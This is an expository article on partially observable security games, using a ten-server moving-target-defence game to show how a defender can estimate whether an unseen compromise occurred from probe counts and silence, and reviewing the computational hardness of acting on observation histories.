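# Compact histories in security games: how a defender who cannot see a compromise can act on the time since the last probe

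## The game between attacker and defender, and what the defender cannot see

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between an attacker, who tries to take over computer systems, and a defender, who tries to keep control of them. Researchers use such games to work out how often an organisation should clean its machines, change its passwords or replace its cryptographic keys. Some of these games model moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the configuration of its systems so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. Every change has a drawback, usually some time offline, so the defender has to choose when to make one. That choice would be fairly easy if the defender could see which machines the attacker already controls, but in many of these games it cannot.

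In such a game, the defender might reset a server at step 100 and see it come back online at step 107. The defender then sees the attacker try to break in at steps 110, 112 and 115, but sees no more attempts for the next fifteen steps. All three attempts may have failed, and the attacker may have moved on to another machine. Or the attempt at step 115 may have succeeded, and the attacker may have stopped because it already controls the server. The defender wants to leave a healthy server running and reset a compromised one immediately, but its record of this server is the same in both cases.

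*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Moving Target Defense* (Prakash and Wellman, 2015) defines a game in which the defender cannot see a compromise. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2020) uses a slightly modified version of it to train defenders by trial and error.

### The rules of the server game

There are ten servers, all in the defender's hands at the start, and the game runs for 1,000 steps. In each step each player takes one action or none. (The original game lets a player act on several servers at once.)

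The attacker's only action is a probe, an attack attempt on one server. If the attacker has already probed that server ρ times since its last reset, the next probe takes control of it with probability

1 − e^(−α(ρ+1)),

where α, the knowledge gain, is 0.05. A first probe therefore succeeds 4.9% of the time, a second 9.5%, a third 13.9% and a tenth 39.3%. A failed probe still teaches the attacker something, and this is why resetting a healthy server can make sense at all. An attacker whom nobody disturbs needs 5.6 probes on average to take a server. Each probe costs 0.20, which puts the price of a server at about 1.13.

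The defender's only action is to reimage a server, which restores it to a clean state. The server goes offline for 7 steps and comes back under the defender's control, with ρ at zero. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Adaptive Cyber-Defense Scenario* (Wellman and Prakash, 2014) specified the corner cases for an earlier version with three servers and continuous time. A probe on an offline server does nothing. A probe on a server the attacker already controls leaves it under the attacker's control and adds one to ρ.

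If the defender never reimages, an attacker that probes one server it does not yet hold at each step needs about 56 steps to take all ten. It then keeps them for the remaining 940 or so steps.

The formula for a probe's success can be read another way. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) reduces the game to a single server and gives the same expression, but its transition probabilities keep the chance of success at 1 − e^(−α) for every probe, however many came before, which makes the attack memoryless. With α = 0.05, a takeover would then need 20.5 probes on average instead of 5.6, so numbers from one version do not apply to the other.

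### What each side is playing for

Both players score each step with the same S-shaped curve,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(x − 0.2))),

where x is a share of the ten servers. A weight w between 0 and 1 decides which share counts:

payoff = w · f(share online and in the player's control) + (1 − w) · f(that share plus the share offline).

In the main setting, the defender has w = 1 and earns rewards only from servers that are both online and under its control. The attacker has w = 0, so it earns as much from an offline server as from one it has taken over, and each probe reduces its reward by 0.20. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, and these discount weights add up to almost exactly 100 over 1,000 steps.

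Eghtesad and colleagues print the curve without the "1 +" in the denominator. That must be a slip, since a defender holding every server would then earn about 54.6 per step. With the "1 +" restored, a step in which the defender holds every server is worth 0.982 to the defender and 0.269 to the attacker. Multiplied by 100, these match the 98.20 and 26.89 that they report for a game in which nobody acts. The restored curve also closely matches their results when the defender reimages a random server every four steps and the attacker does nothing. On average 1.75 servers are then offline, which gives about 96 for the defender and 46 for the attacker, compared with the reported 95.83 and 46.03.

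| Servers online and in the defender's control | Defender's payoff per step | Attacker's payoff per step, before probe costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.982 | 0.269 |
| 9 | 0.971 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.982 |

In the table, losing one server out of ten lowers the defender's payoff by 0.011 per step and raises the attacker's by 0.109, so the game is not zero-sum, and the attacker's first server matters far more to the attacker than to the defender. An offline server counts the same as a stolen one for both players. Reimaging a stolen server therefore doesn't lower the defender's payoff during the 7 steps offline, and afterwards the defender has the server back. Reimaging a healthy server while holding the other nine lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.08 over those 7 steps and raises the attacker's by about 0.76, but it also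 erases whatever progress the attacker had made. Whether a reimage is worthwhile depends largely on whether the server has been stolen, which the defender cannot see.

Some other weights make the game uninteresting. A defender with w = 0 cares only about confidentiality and values an offline server as much as a working one, so it can reimage constantly at no loss. In Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, an earlier version of the same work, such a defender gets 98.20 and an attacker who wants control gets 26.89, the same payoffs as if nobody had attacked.

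The discount factor of 0.99 also matters. Eghtesad and colleagues point out that with a more usual 0.9, a player may do best never to act, since the costs come early and the benefits late. For example, at 0.9 an attacker gains about 1.09 from holding a first server forever, less than the 1.13 it costs to take. At 0.99 the same server is worth nearly 11.

### Who sees what

The defender knows which servers are online and when the others will return. It sees each probe with probability 1 − ν, where ν is the miss rate, but never sees whether a probe succeeded. In the baseline game ν is 0, so the defender can count the probes exactly but still does not know who controls the server. It can be certain only after it reimages a server, which is clean for the 7 steps it is offline and then until the next probe. The defender also does not learn whether a reimage was necessary, at least under the rules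 of Wellman and Prakash, where it observes the server's condition just after the reset and not just before.

The payoff must also be hidden from the defender, because a defender who saw it drop from 0.982 to 0.971 with every server online would know they had lost control of one.

The attacker always knows which servers it holds, because it learns when a probe succeeds and when a reimage takes a server back. But it can lose track of its progress on the other servers, because if the defender reimages one of them, the attacker finds out only by probing it. Suppose the attacker has failed three times on a server and expects its fourth probe to succeed with probability 18.1%. If the defender has reimaged that server in the meantime and it is back online, the true probability is 4.9%.

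So each side has a blind spot, and the defender's is much worse. Some researchers widen this gap on purpose in their models. Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, study one-sided games, in which the attacker sees everything and the defender only part, partly out of caution, because a defender who can win such a game can also win when the attacker sees less. Datar and Dujardin go further and let the attacker's strategy depend on the defender's current belief, the probability that the defender assigns to a takeover. A real attacker could hardly know that probability when the defender misses some probes.

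A lack of probes is informative only because attackers tend to stop probing a server once they control it. Wellman and Prakash based a defender's rule on that tendency, in which the defender reimages a server after a set number of probes, or after at least one probe followed by a long enough quiet spell. They also gave the attacker the obvious counterstrategy of probing servers it already controls so that they never look quiet. Each of these extra probes lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.20, and its only benefit is to mislead the defender.

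### State, observation, history, policy

These words have exact meanings in the literature, and the quiet server can illustrate all of them.

The *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment. For each server, it consists of the number of probes since the last reimage, which player controls the server, and whether the server is online or, if not, when the defender reimaged it. At step 130, the quiet server's state is either (3 probes, defender, online) or (3 probes, attacker, online).

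An *observation* is the part of this that a player can see. The defender's observation of the server is (3 probes, online) in both cases. The attacker's observation includes the name of the player in control.

A *history* is everything a player has observed and done so far, in order. For this server, the history is a reimage at step 100, a return online at 107, probes at 110, 112 and 115, and then no probes until 130. The history also covers the other nine servers, and probes on those can be strong evidence about this one. For example, one standard attacker in this literature always probes the server it has probed most among those it does not yet control. If the defender knows it faces this attacker, misses no probes, and sees the next one land at step 116 on a server with no earlier probes, then the first server must have been compromised. If the attacker picks targets at random, the same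 probe is only weak evidence of a compromise.

A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that turns what a player knows into an action. One example is "Reimage any server that has had at least one probe and then none for 15 steps", which would reimage the quiet server at step 130. Eghtesad and colleagues at first define a policy as a function of the latest observation alone, but they note that a player who sees only part of the state should consider its whole history. This matters for the defender because the latest observation, three probes and online, would be the same at step 116 as at step 130. A policy that used only that observation could not tell a short silence from a long one.

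### One player's problem and two players' game

If the attacker's strategy is fixed and the defender knows it, the defender faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is a one-player decision problem with a hidden state. Eghtesad and colleagues define it by its possible states, the actions, the rules by which the state changes, the rewards and the rules of observation. In the server game the defender has eleven actions, since it can reimage one of the ten servers or do nothing. The state changes according to the probe formula, the effect of a reimage and the attacker's strategy. If that strategy depends on something only the attacker remembers, such as when it last probed each server, the hidden state must include that too. An optimal policy for this problem is the defender's best response to that attacker.

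The attacker's problem is easier if it can see everything. In Datar and Dujardin's single-server game, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process when the defender's strategy is fixed, but the defender must solve a partially observable one (a POMDP) even when the attacker's strategy is fixed.

When neither strategy is fixed, the result is a *partially observable stochastic game*. It has the same elements as a POMDP, but each player has its own actions, observations and rewards, and the next state depends on what both players do. The game is harder than a POMDP because the probability that the quiet server is compromised, which the next section works out, depends on the attacker's strategy. The attacker may choose that strategy with the defender's policy in mind, and the defender may then want a different policy. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies, possibly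 randomized, from which neither player gains by changing alone. Eghtesad and colleagues call their model a multi-agent POMDP, which here means the same kind of game.

Most recent work on larger networks keeps this form. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulated network game, the attacker does not know the network's layout at the start, but only the attacker knows which devices it has compromised. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), both players also act on their observation histories, but the state is far richer and includes privileges, vulnerabilities and the defences in place. Unlike the ten-server game, this one is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains the defender loses.

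### FlipIt

The same literature often uses a much simpler game, *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a machine. Either player may move at any time, for a fixed cost, and a move always takes control. Moves are hidden, and a player can learn who held the resource only by moving. Each player's benefit is the fraction of time it is in control minus the cost of its moves per unit of time. In the basic version a player gets no useful feedback even when it moves, so it can plan its whole schedule in advance. One common schedule is the renewal strategy, which draws the waiting times between moves independently from one fixed distribution. FlipIt has no probes to count and no gradual progress towards a takeover, and neither player sees more than the other, so the time since its own last move is almost the only thing a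 player can act on.

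## Estimating whether a server is compromised from probes and silence

At step 130, the quiet server has been probed three times since its reset, at steps 110, 112 and 115, and not at all in the last fifteen steps. The defender's belief is the probability that the attacker now holds the server. To calculate it, the defender needs the rules of the game, its own record of the server and an assumption about how the attacker behaves. The result depends heavily on that assumption.

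The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which for a single server reads

belief = P(record and compromised) / [P(record and compromised) + P(record and not compromised)].

P(record and compromised) is the probability that events produce exactly the defender's record and leave the attacker in control. The defender calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the events that must have happened. Any factor that appears in every product cancels, which shortens the arithmetic.

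In the example, α is 0.05, the defender sees every probe, and the attacker probes this server with probability 0.1 in each step, as it would if it picked one of ten servers at random each time.

### An attacker that stops once it holds the server

Attacker A never probes a server it already holds, so the first two of its three probes must have failed. The third had a success probability of 1 − e^(−0.05 × 3) = 1 − e^(−0.15) = 0.139, so right after step 115 the defender's belief that the server is compromised is 0.14.

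Now add n silent steps. If the third probe succeeded, silence is certain, because A has stopped. If it failed, A is still trying, and each silent step has probability 0.9. The two products are

third probe succeeded: K × 0.139 × 1

third probe failed: K × 0.861 × 0.9^n

where K collects the factors they share, namely the chance that A probed at steps 110, 112 and 115 and at no other step before 115, and the chance that the first two probes failed. K cancels, which leaves

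belief after n silent steps = 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.861 × 0.9^n).

- After 10 silent steps, 0.9^10 = 0.349 and the belief is 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.300) = 0.32.
- After 20, 0.9^20 = 0.122 and the belief is 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.105) = 0.57.
- After 30, 0.9^30 = 0.042 and the belief is 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.036) = 0.79.

For the quiet server at step 130, n is 15 and the belief is 0.44. The belief passes one half at the eighteenth silent step. Expressed as odds, the belief that A holds the server starts at 0.162 to 1, and each silent step multiplies the odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

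Against this attacker, a new probe after a long silence lowers the defender's belief that the server is compromised. If A probes again after 30 silent steps, the defender learns that the server was still its own until that moment, and the belief falls from 0.79 to 1 − e^(−0.20) = 0.18.

One of the standard defenders in the server game, which Eghtesad and colleagues call Control-Threshold, assumes that every probe before the last one failed and uses the last probe's chance of success as the probability that the server is compromised. Against attacker A, this is the correct belief at the moment of the last probe. But the rule ignores the time since then, so after 30 steps without a probe it would still use 0.14, while Bayes' rule gives 0.79.

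The calculation above uses only this server's own record. A defender that watches all ten servers can make a better estimate, because the attacker has only one action per step. Suppose that A picks one of the ten at random in each step and skips its turn if it already holds that server. If A probes another server, the lack of a probe on this one is not evidence of a compromise, because A could not have probed both. A step with no probe on any server is much stronger evidence than silence on this server alone, because A must have picked a server it holds. If the defender has just reimaged the other nine, A must hold this one.

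### An attacker that keeps probing regardless

Attacker B also probes the server with probability 0.1 per step, but it does so whether or not it holds the server. Any of its three probes may have succeeded. The chance that all three failed is

e^(−0.05) × e^(−0.10) × e^(−0.15) = e^(−0.30) = 0.741,

so the belief after the third probe is 1 − 0.741 = 0.26. This is the sum of 0.049 for a takeover at the first probe, 0.091 at the second and 0.120 at the third.

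A silent step has probability 0.9 if B holds the server and 0.9 if it does not. After n silent steps, both products in Bayes' rule carry the factor 0.9^n, which cancels:

0.259 × 0.9^n / (0.259 × 0.9^n + 0.741 × 0.9^n) = 0.26.

The belief is 0.26 after one silent step and 0.26 after a thousand.

How the defender interprets a probe also depends on the attacker. A fourth probe raises the belief about B's server from 0.26 to 1 − e^(−0.50) = 0.39, whereas the same probe after 30 silent steps lowers the belief about A's server to 0.18. After ten probes in a row, the belief is 0.39 against A and 0.94 against B. A defender who only counts probes is therefore implicitly making a guess about the attacker.

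### The same record under other assumptions

The attacker that Wellman and Prakash designed to hide its successes falls between attackers A and B. It may probe any server it does not control, and any server that has not been probed for τ time units, with τ between 1 and 35 in their simulations. Suppose τ is 13 and the attacker probes each eligible server with probability 0.1. The first 13 silent steps are then as informative as they are against A. From the fourteenth step on, a compromised server is as likely to be probed as a healthy one, so the defender's belief that the server is compromised stays at 0.39 however long the silence lasts.

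The inference from silence also depends on the assumed rate of probing. *Black Swans in Astronomical Data* (Kipping, 2021) studies an anomaly that astronomers detect once and then never again. If such events occur at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none for a time t is e^(−λt), so a gap much longer than 1/λ is improbable. For attacker A the typical gap is 10 steps, and a silence of 30 steps has a chance of only 4% if A is still trying. In Kipping's problem, however, the rate is unknown, and a long silence is also evidence that the rate is low. The defender has the same difficulty. If A probes with probability 0.02 per step instead of 0.1, thirty silent steps raise the belief that the server is compromised only to 0.23.

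The attacker may also lose interest. If it stops probing a server after either a success or three failures, the defender sees the same silence either way, and the belief that the server is compromised stays at 0.14.

| Assumed attacker | Belief right after the third probe | After 10 silent steps | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops once it holds the server | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
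| Like A, but probes held servers after 13 quiet steps | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| B: keeps probing regardless | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Like A, but probes five times less often | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Like A, but gives up after three failures | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The defender's record is identical across each column, and so are the rules of the game. Only the assumed attacker differs.

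A defender who is unsure which attacker it faces can also assign probabilities to the attackers and update them in the same way. Suppose it starts out thinking A and B are equally likely. Three probes raise the probability of B to 54%, because A could have made the third probe only if its first two had failed. Silence then raises the probability of A, which reaches 78% after 30 silent steps. The defender's belief that the server is compromised is the average of its beliefs under A and B, weighted by these probabilities. This average is 0.20 right after the third probe and 0.78 × 0.79 + 0.22 × 0.26 ≈ 0.68 after 30 silent steps.

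*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence method on this idea. Each player holds a conjecture, a probability distribution over possible models of the game and the opponent, and revises it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The method allows for the true model not being among the candidates. The paper's motivating example is NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. NotPetya was in fact built to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

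Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures converge to the best fits among the candidates, but in the server example the best fit can be poor. Suppose the defender considers only A and B, while the real attacker gives up after three failures. As the silence lengthens, B becomes a very unlikely explanation. The defender's weight on A then approaches 1, and so does its belief that the server is compromised, although the true chance is still 0.14.

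### Why a game makes this harder than a one-player problem

In a POMDP, the one-player problem with a hidden state, none of this trouble arises, because the rules by which the state changes are fixed and the player knows them. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, sets the two cases side by side. In a POMDP the new belief in a state s, after action a and observation o, is proportional to

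z(o | s) × Σ over s′ of f(s | s′, a) × b(s′).

Here b(s′) is the old belief in state s′, f is the chance of moving from s′ to s, and z is the chance of observing o in state s. Dividing by the total over all states makes the beliefs add up to 1. In a game where only the defender has a blind spot, its new belief is proportional to

z(o | s) × Σ over s′ and a_A of π_A(a_A | b, s′) × f(s | s′, a_D, a_A) × b(s′).

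The new term is π_A, the attacker's strategy, which gives the probability of each attacker action a_A. It depends on b because this attacker knows the defender's belief. The defender must assume some π_A to compute the update.

In the server game the defender observes the probe itself, so the observation probability z depends on the attacker's action and moves inside the sum. After one silent step against attacker A, the compromised state has weight 0.139 × 1 = 0.139 and the healthy state has weight 0.861 × 0.9 = 0.775, so the new belief that the server is compromised is 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.775) = 0.152. Thirty such updates give the same 0.79 as before.

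Each fixed attacker policy π_A gives the defender a separate POMDP. For the same server, attackers A and B produce POMDPs with the same actions and observations but different beliefs.

If the defender remembers everything, its belief about whether the server is compromised doesn't depend on the strategy it has been following. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) recalls this as a standard result for POMDPs. For example, if the defender knows that it reimaged the server at step 100, its reason for doing so adds nothing to its estimate. The other players' strategies do matter, because a player's information depends on how the others chose their actions. The paper first treats players who know each other's strategies. Its second part covers players who can deviate in secret, and there each player forms beliefs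 from a prediction of the others' strategies. If the others play as predicted, the player's beliefs are still independent of its own strategy.

Attacker A's silence is a form of signaling. In *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, which includes cyber-security among its cases, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) say that signaling occurs when a player's actions depend on private information relevant to the others, so that the others can infer some of it. A's choice to probe depends on whether it holds the server, which only A knows. B acts the same way whether or not it holds the server, so the defender learns nothing from B's silence.

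Ouyang and colleagues also note that the players' beliefs and strategies depend on each other, so neither can be worked out first. Suppose a defender assumes it faces attacker A and reimages the server when its belief that the server is compromised reaches one half. An attacker who holds the server and knows this can probe it again at the seventeenth silent step, which lowers the defender's belief from 0.49 to 0.18. The probe reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.20, which it recovers by holding its first stolen server for less than two extra steps. But an attacker who does this no longer behaves like attacker A, so the defender's beliefs are wrong.

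The usual solution is to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which every player's strategy is a best response at every point of the game given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. In such an equilibrium the defender's assumption about the attacker is correct by definition. Algorithms that search for an equilibrium often assume the same knowledge. For example, *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) computes beliefs on the assumption that both players know the opponent's strategy for the current stage. This is reasonable as a step in a computation, but a defender on a real network does not know the attacker's strategy.

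Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, remove the circle by assuming strategy independence of beliefs. Under this condition, given what all the players know in common, the probabilities of the hidden state and of the players' private information are the same under any two strategies that could have led there. A single fixed rule then updates the beliefs however the players behave, which makes the game far easier to analyse. The server game does not meet the condition. If the attacker knows the defender's whole record, as Hammar and colleagues assume in their own game, that record is common knowledge, yet three probes give a probability of compromise of 0.14 under attacker A and 0.26 under attacker B, before the silence begins.

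### When the defender misses some probes

With a miss rate ν above 0, a step in which the defender sees nothing may hide a probe. If attacker A is still trying, the chance of such a step rises from 0.9 to

1 − 0.1 × (1 − ν).

At ν = 0.5, each step is silent with probability 0.95, and a run of 30 silent steps has probability 0.21 instead of 0.04. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that the attacker has stopped.

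The arithmetic is that of any imperfect detector. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the probability that a target is present after a negative reading as

(1 − Pd) × prior / [(1 − Pd) × prior + (1 − Pfa) × (1 − prior)],

where Pd is the chance of detecting a target that is there and Pfa the chance of a false alarm. In the server game the "target" is an attacker still working on the server, Pd is 0.1 × (1 − ν) in each step, and there are no false alarms. The nearer Pd is to zero, the less a negative reading moves the prior.

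But missed probes also raise the probability of compromise, since one of them may have taken the server. The table below includes both effects for ν = 0.5. It assumes for simplicity that the defender knows there were exactly three probes up to step 115 and misses half of all later probes.

| Silent steps | Attacker A, every probe seen | Attacker A, half missed | Attacker B, every probe seen | Attacker B, half missed |
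|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Against A, the belief rises more slowly, because the weaker evidence from silence outweighs the added chance of an unseen takeover. If hidden probes could never succeed, the belief would reach only 0.43 after 30 steps, and the chance of an unseen takeover accounts for the rest. Against B, the belief now rises with time. Silence is still no evidence about who holds the server, but B has kept probing, and some of the probes the defender missed may have succeeded. The two attackers become harder to tell apart, and the choice between them matters somewhat less.

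Datar and Dujardin's single-server belief update takes the miss rate ν and the attacker's strategy as inputs, but its formula for a silent step includes only the chance of an unseen takeover. It leaves out the possibility that the attacker is silent because it has already taken over and stopped probing. This omission is odd because they also show that an attacker who probes while the defender is in control does best to stop after taking over, as attacker A does. The formula also weights a hidden probe by 1 − ν, which looks like a slip, since by their definition of ν the weight should be ν. As written, hidden probes count most when the defender misses nothing. With the weight corrected, a defender who sees every probe would learn nothing from silence under this formula, even if the attacker always stops after a takeover.

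Assuming that the defender knows the probe count is also unrealistic. If the defender has a 50% chance of missing each probe, three visible probes may mean there were three, four or six in total, and the next probe's chance of success differs in each case. The defender then needs a probability for every combination of probe count and owner, and has to update them all at every step.

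## What it costs to remember every observation

A defender could skip these probabilities and act directly on its record of observations and actions. In each step of the ten-server game, the defender makes one of 11 observations (a probe on one server, or none) and takes one of 11 actions. Recording a step takes about 7 bits, so a game of 1,000 steps fits into less than a kilobyte. But a policy that lists an action for every possible record would be impractically large.

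### Counting the histories

Each step can go up to 11 × 11 = 121 ways, so there are up to 121^10 (about 7 × 10^20) histories after 10 steps and up to about 10^2083 after 1,000. Some researchers leave out the last action because the player has not chosen it yet, which reduces the 10-step count to about 6 × 10^19. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) defines histories this way.

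A defender with a fixed, non-random policy never meets most of these histories, because its policy and past observations determine its past actions. Only the observations vary, which leaves 11^10, or about 26 billion, possible sequences after ten steps. That number grows elevenfold with each step, so at one byte per entry, the table for the twelfth step alone would take about 3 terabytes.

Many histories also lead to the same belief. If the defender knows the attacker's strategy, it can act on its belief about the hidden state and lose nothing, a standard result that Kara and Yüksel (2020) recall in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*. But the belief needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of servers that the attacker might hold. Even if the defender rounds these probabilities to tenths, about 4 × 10^23 beliefs remain. The literature calls the growth in the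 number of histories the curse of history and the growth in the number of beliefs the curse of dimensionality, terms that Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) use in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*.

With the probe count capped at 10, each server can be in one of 28 conditions (11 under the defender's control, 10 under the attacker's and 7 offline), so ten servers have 28^10, or about 3 × 10^14, joint states. Even a defender who could see everything would have too many states to list in a table.

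### What the hardness results rule out

A huge table does not prove that a problem is hard, since a faster algorithm might avoid writing the table out. For POMDPs in general, though, a polynomial-time algorithm probably does not exist. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon problem, in which play ends after a known number of steps, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but few researchers expect it to happen.

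They also showed that, most likely, no efficient program can carry out an optimal policy step by step, even after unlimited preparation, so a defender cannot count on doing all the hard work before the game starts. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the point to near-optimal policies. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a short description, so in those problems no small table over a compact summary can come close to the optimum.

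These are worst-case results, so they leave open whether the server game is a hard POMDP or an easy one. Golowich and colleagues point out that in the simpler of the 1987 constructions, the player gets no information about the hidden state. The defender in the server game at least sees probes.

In games without an end, what an algorithm can compute depends on whether later rewards are discounted. Without discounting, no algorithm can compute the best probability of ever reaching a target state, or even approximate it to within a third. Madani, Hanks and Condon established this result, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. With discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns at least a given amount, but one can approximate the best value as closely as anyone likes, because later rewards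 shrink geometrically.

The server game stops after 1,000 steps, so undecidability does not apply to it. Letting it run forever would change little, because at a discount factor of 0.99 everything after step 1,000 is worth at most 0.004 to the defender, out of a possible 98.20. But even an approximate solution can take a lot of computation. To get within one point of the best total by looking ahead, the defender would have to plan for about 460 steps, over which it could see any of 10^479 observation sequences.

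Limiting the size of the policy in advance makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy of limited size for a finite-horizon problem is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. In *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024) study games that go on forever and limit the number of memory states each player may use. With this limit, an algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether an approximate equilibrium exists. Without it, finding the best finite-memory strategy is undecidable even for a single player. Approximating the best value for a player with no memory is still NP-hard, even when the only random event is the first move.

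### Two players with private histories

If the attacker also adapts, each player has a history that the other cannot see. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, reviews how the difficulty grows. A single player's finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. For several players who cooperate but observe different things, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. For two competing teams, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) proved in *Competition Adds Complexity* that the problem is complete for NEXP^NP, where the computer can also get the answer to any NP problem in one step.

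The proof for cooperating players shows why private information makes the problem harder. Two players must show that they can tile a huge board under rules about which tiles may touch. Each learns the position of one random square and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. They can count on a reward only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board. A single player who saw both squares could just pick two tiles that fit.

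Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proof needs at least two players on each team, so it does not cover one attacker against one defender. Allen instead asks whether the first team has a policy with a positive expected reward as long as the other team expects one too, a question that is just as hard for teams of any size. In the server game the answer is trivial, since the defender never earns less than 0.269 per step. To make the question nontrivial, one would have to subtract a target from the payoff, say 0.9 per step.

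Finding even an approximate equilibrium can be hard. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) considers games where observations are informative about the state and games where players share some of what they know. With only one of these conditions, the problem is still PSPACE-hard, even in zero-sum games. With both, and with strategy independence of beliefs, an algorithm can find approximate equilibria much faster by keeping only recent shared information. The server game lacks strategy independence, as the previous section showed, and its attacker never reveals which servers it holds.

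### When the defender can afford to forget

The hardness results don't rule out easier special cases. If old observations soon stop mattering, for example, the defender can act on only a window of its last N observations and actions.

A defender who keeps only a window of the last N observations is like one who started N steps ago from a guessed belief. The window works if the guess soon stops mattering. This property is called filter stability, where the filter is the rule that updates the belief. A filter is stable if two defenders who start with different beliefs and then see the same things end up with nearly the same belief.

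Kara and Yüksel prove that a finite window is near-optimal, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the window grows, provided that

(1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q)) < 1.

The overlap between two states is the total probability that their next steps have in common. It is 0 if the states cannot lead to the same place and 1 if they lead to the same places equally often. δ(T) is the smallest overlap for any pair of different states and any action, and δ(Q) is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. The system has to mix its states quickly whatever the player does. If the product is 0.5, the average mismatch between the two beliefs after ten steps is at most 0.002, on a scale where 2 is complete disagreement.

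One of their error bounds also requires a discount factor below 1/(4c + 1), where c limits how strongly a difference between two beliefs carries over to the next step. The server game's discount factor is 0.99, so c would have to be below 0.0025. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) relaxes the conditions, partly by measuring the mismatch with a distance that treats mistaking one state for a similar one as a small error. That helps little here, because the server game has no states between defender control and attacker control.

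Golowich and colleagues require the observations to be informative but put no condition on how the state changes. For some γ above 0, the observations predicted from any two beliefs must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets this condition with γ = 1/2. An approximately optimal policy then needs only a short window, and an algorithm can find it in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. A smaller γ requires a longer window.

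### The quiet server and the window

Kara and Yüksel's condition fails when the defender leaves a server alone, which is most of the time. In their model an observation depends only on the current state, so the state has to include whether the attacker has just probed. The defender sees probes perfectly, which makes δ(Q) zero and the second factor 2, so the first factor has to be below one half. But a server the attacker holds stays held. A healthy server with three earlier probes is probed with probability 0.1 in each step and falls to that probe with probability 0.181, so it falls with probability 0.1 × 0.181 = 0.018 per step. The overlap is therefore at most 0.018, and the product is at least 1.96.

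Reimaging returns a server to the same state whether it was stolen or healthy, so the overlap for that server is 1 and the defender can forget its earlier history. However, the condition depends on the action with the least overlap, which is doing nothing.

The quiet server also fails the condition set by Golowich and colleagues. At step 130 the defender observes the same thing whoever controls the server, so γ is 0. Only the arrival or absence of later probes can reveal who controls the server, and that takes many steps. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a multi-step version of their condition would work.

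One can generously treat the attacker's next move as an observation of the server's owner. Against attacker A, a healthy server produces a probe with probability 0.1 and a stolen one never does, so γ is 0.1. Their bound on the average mismatch after t steps is the number of states times (1 − γ^4)^t. With two states, the bound takes about 30,000 steps to fall below 0.1, but the game lasts only 1,000. Against attacker B, which keeps probing whether or not it has stolen the server, γ is 0 again.

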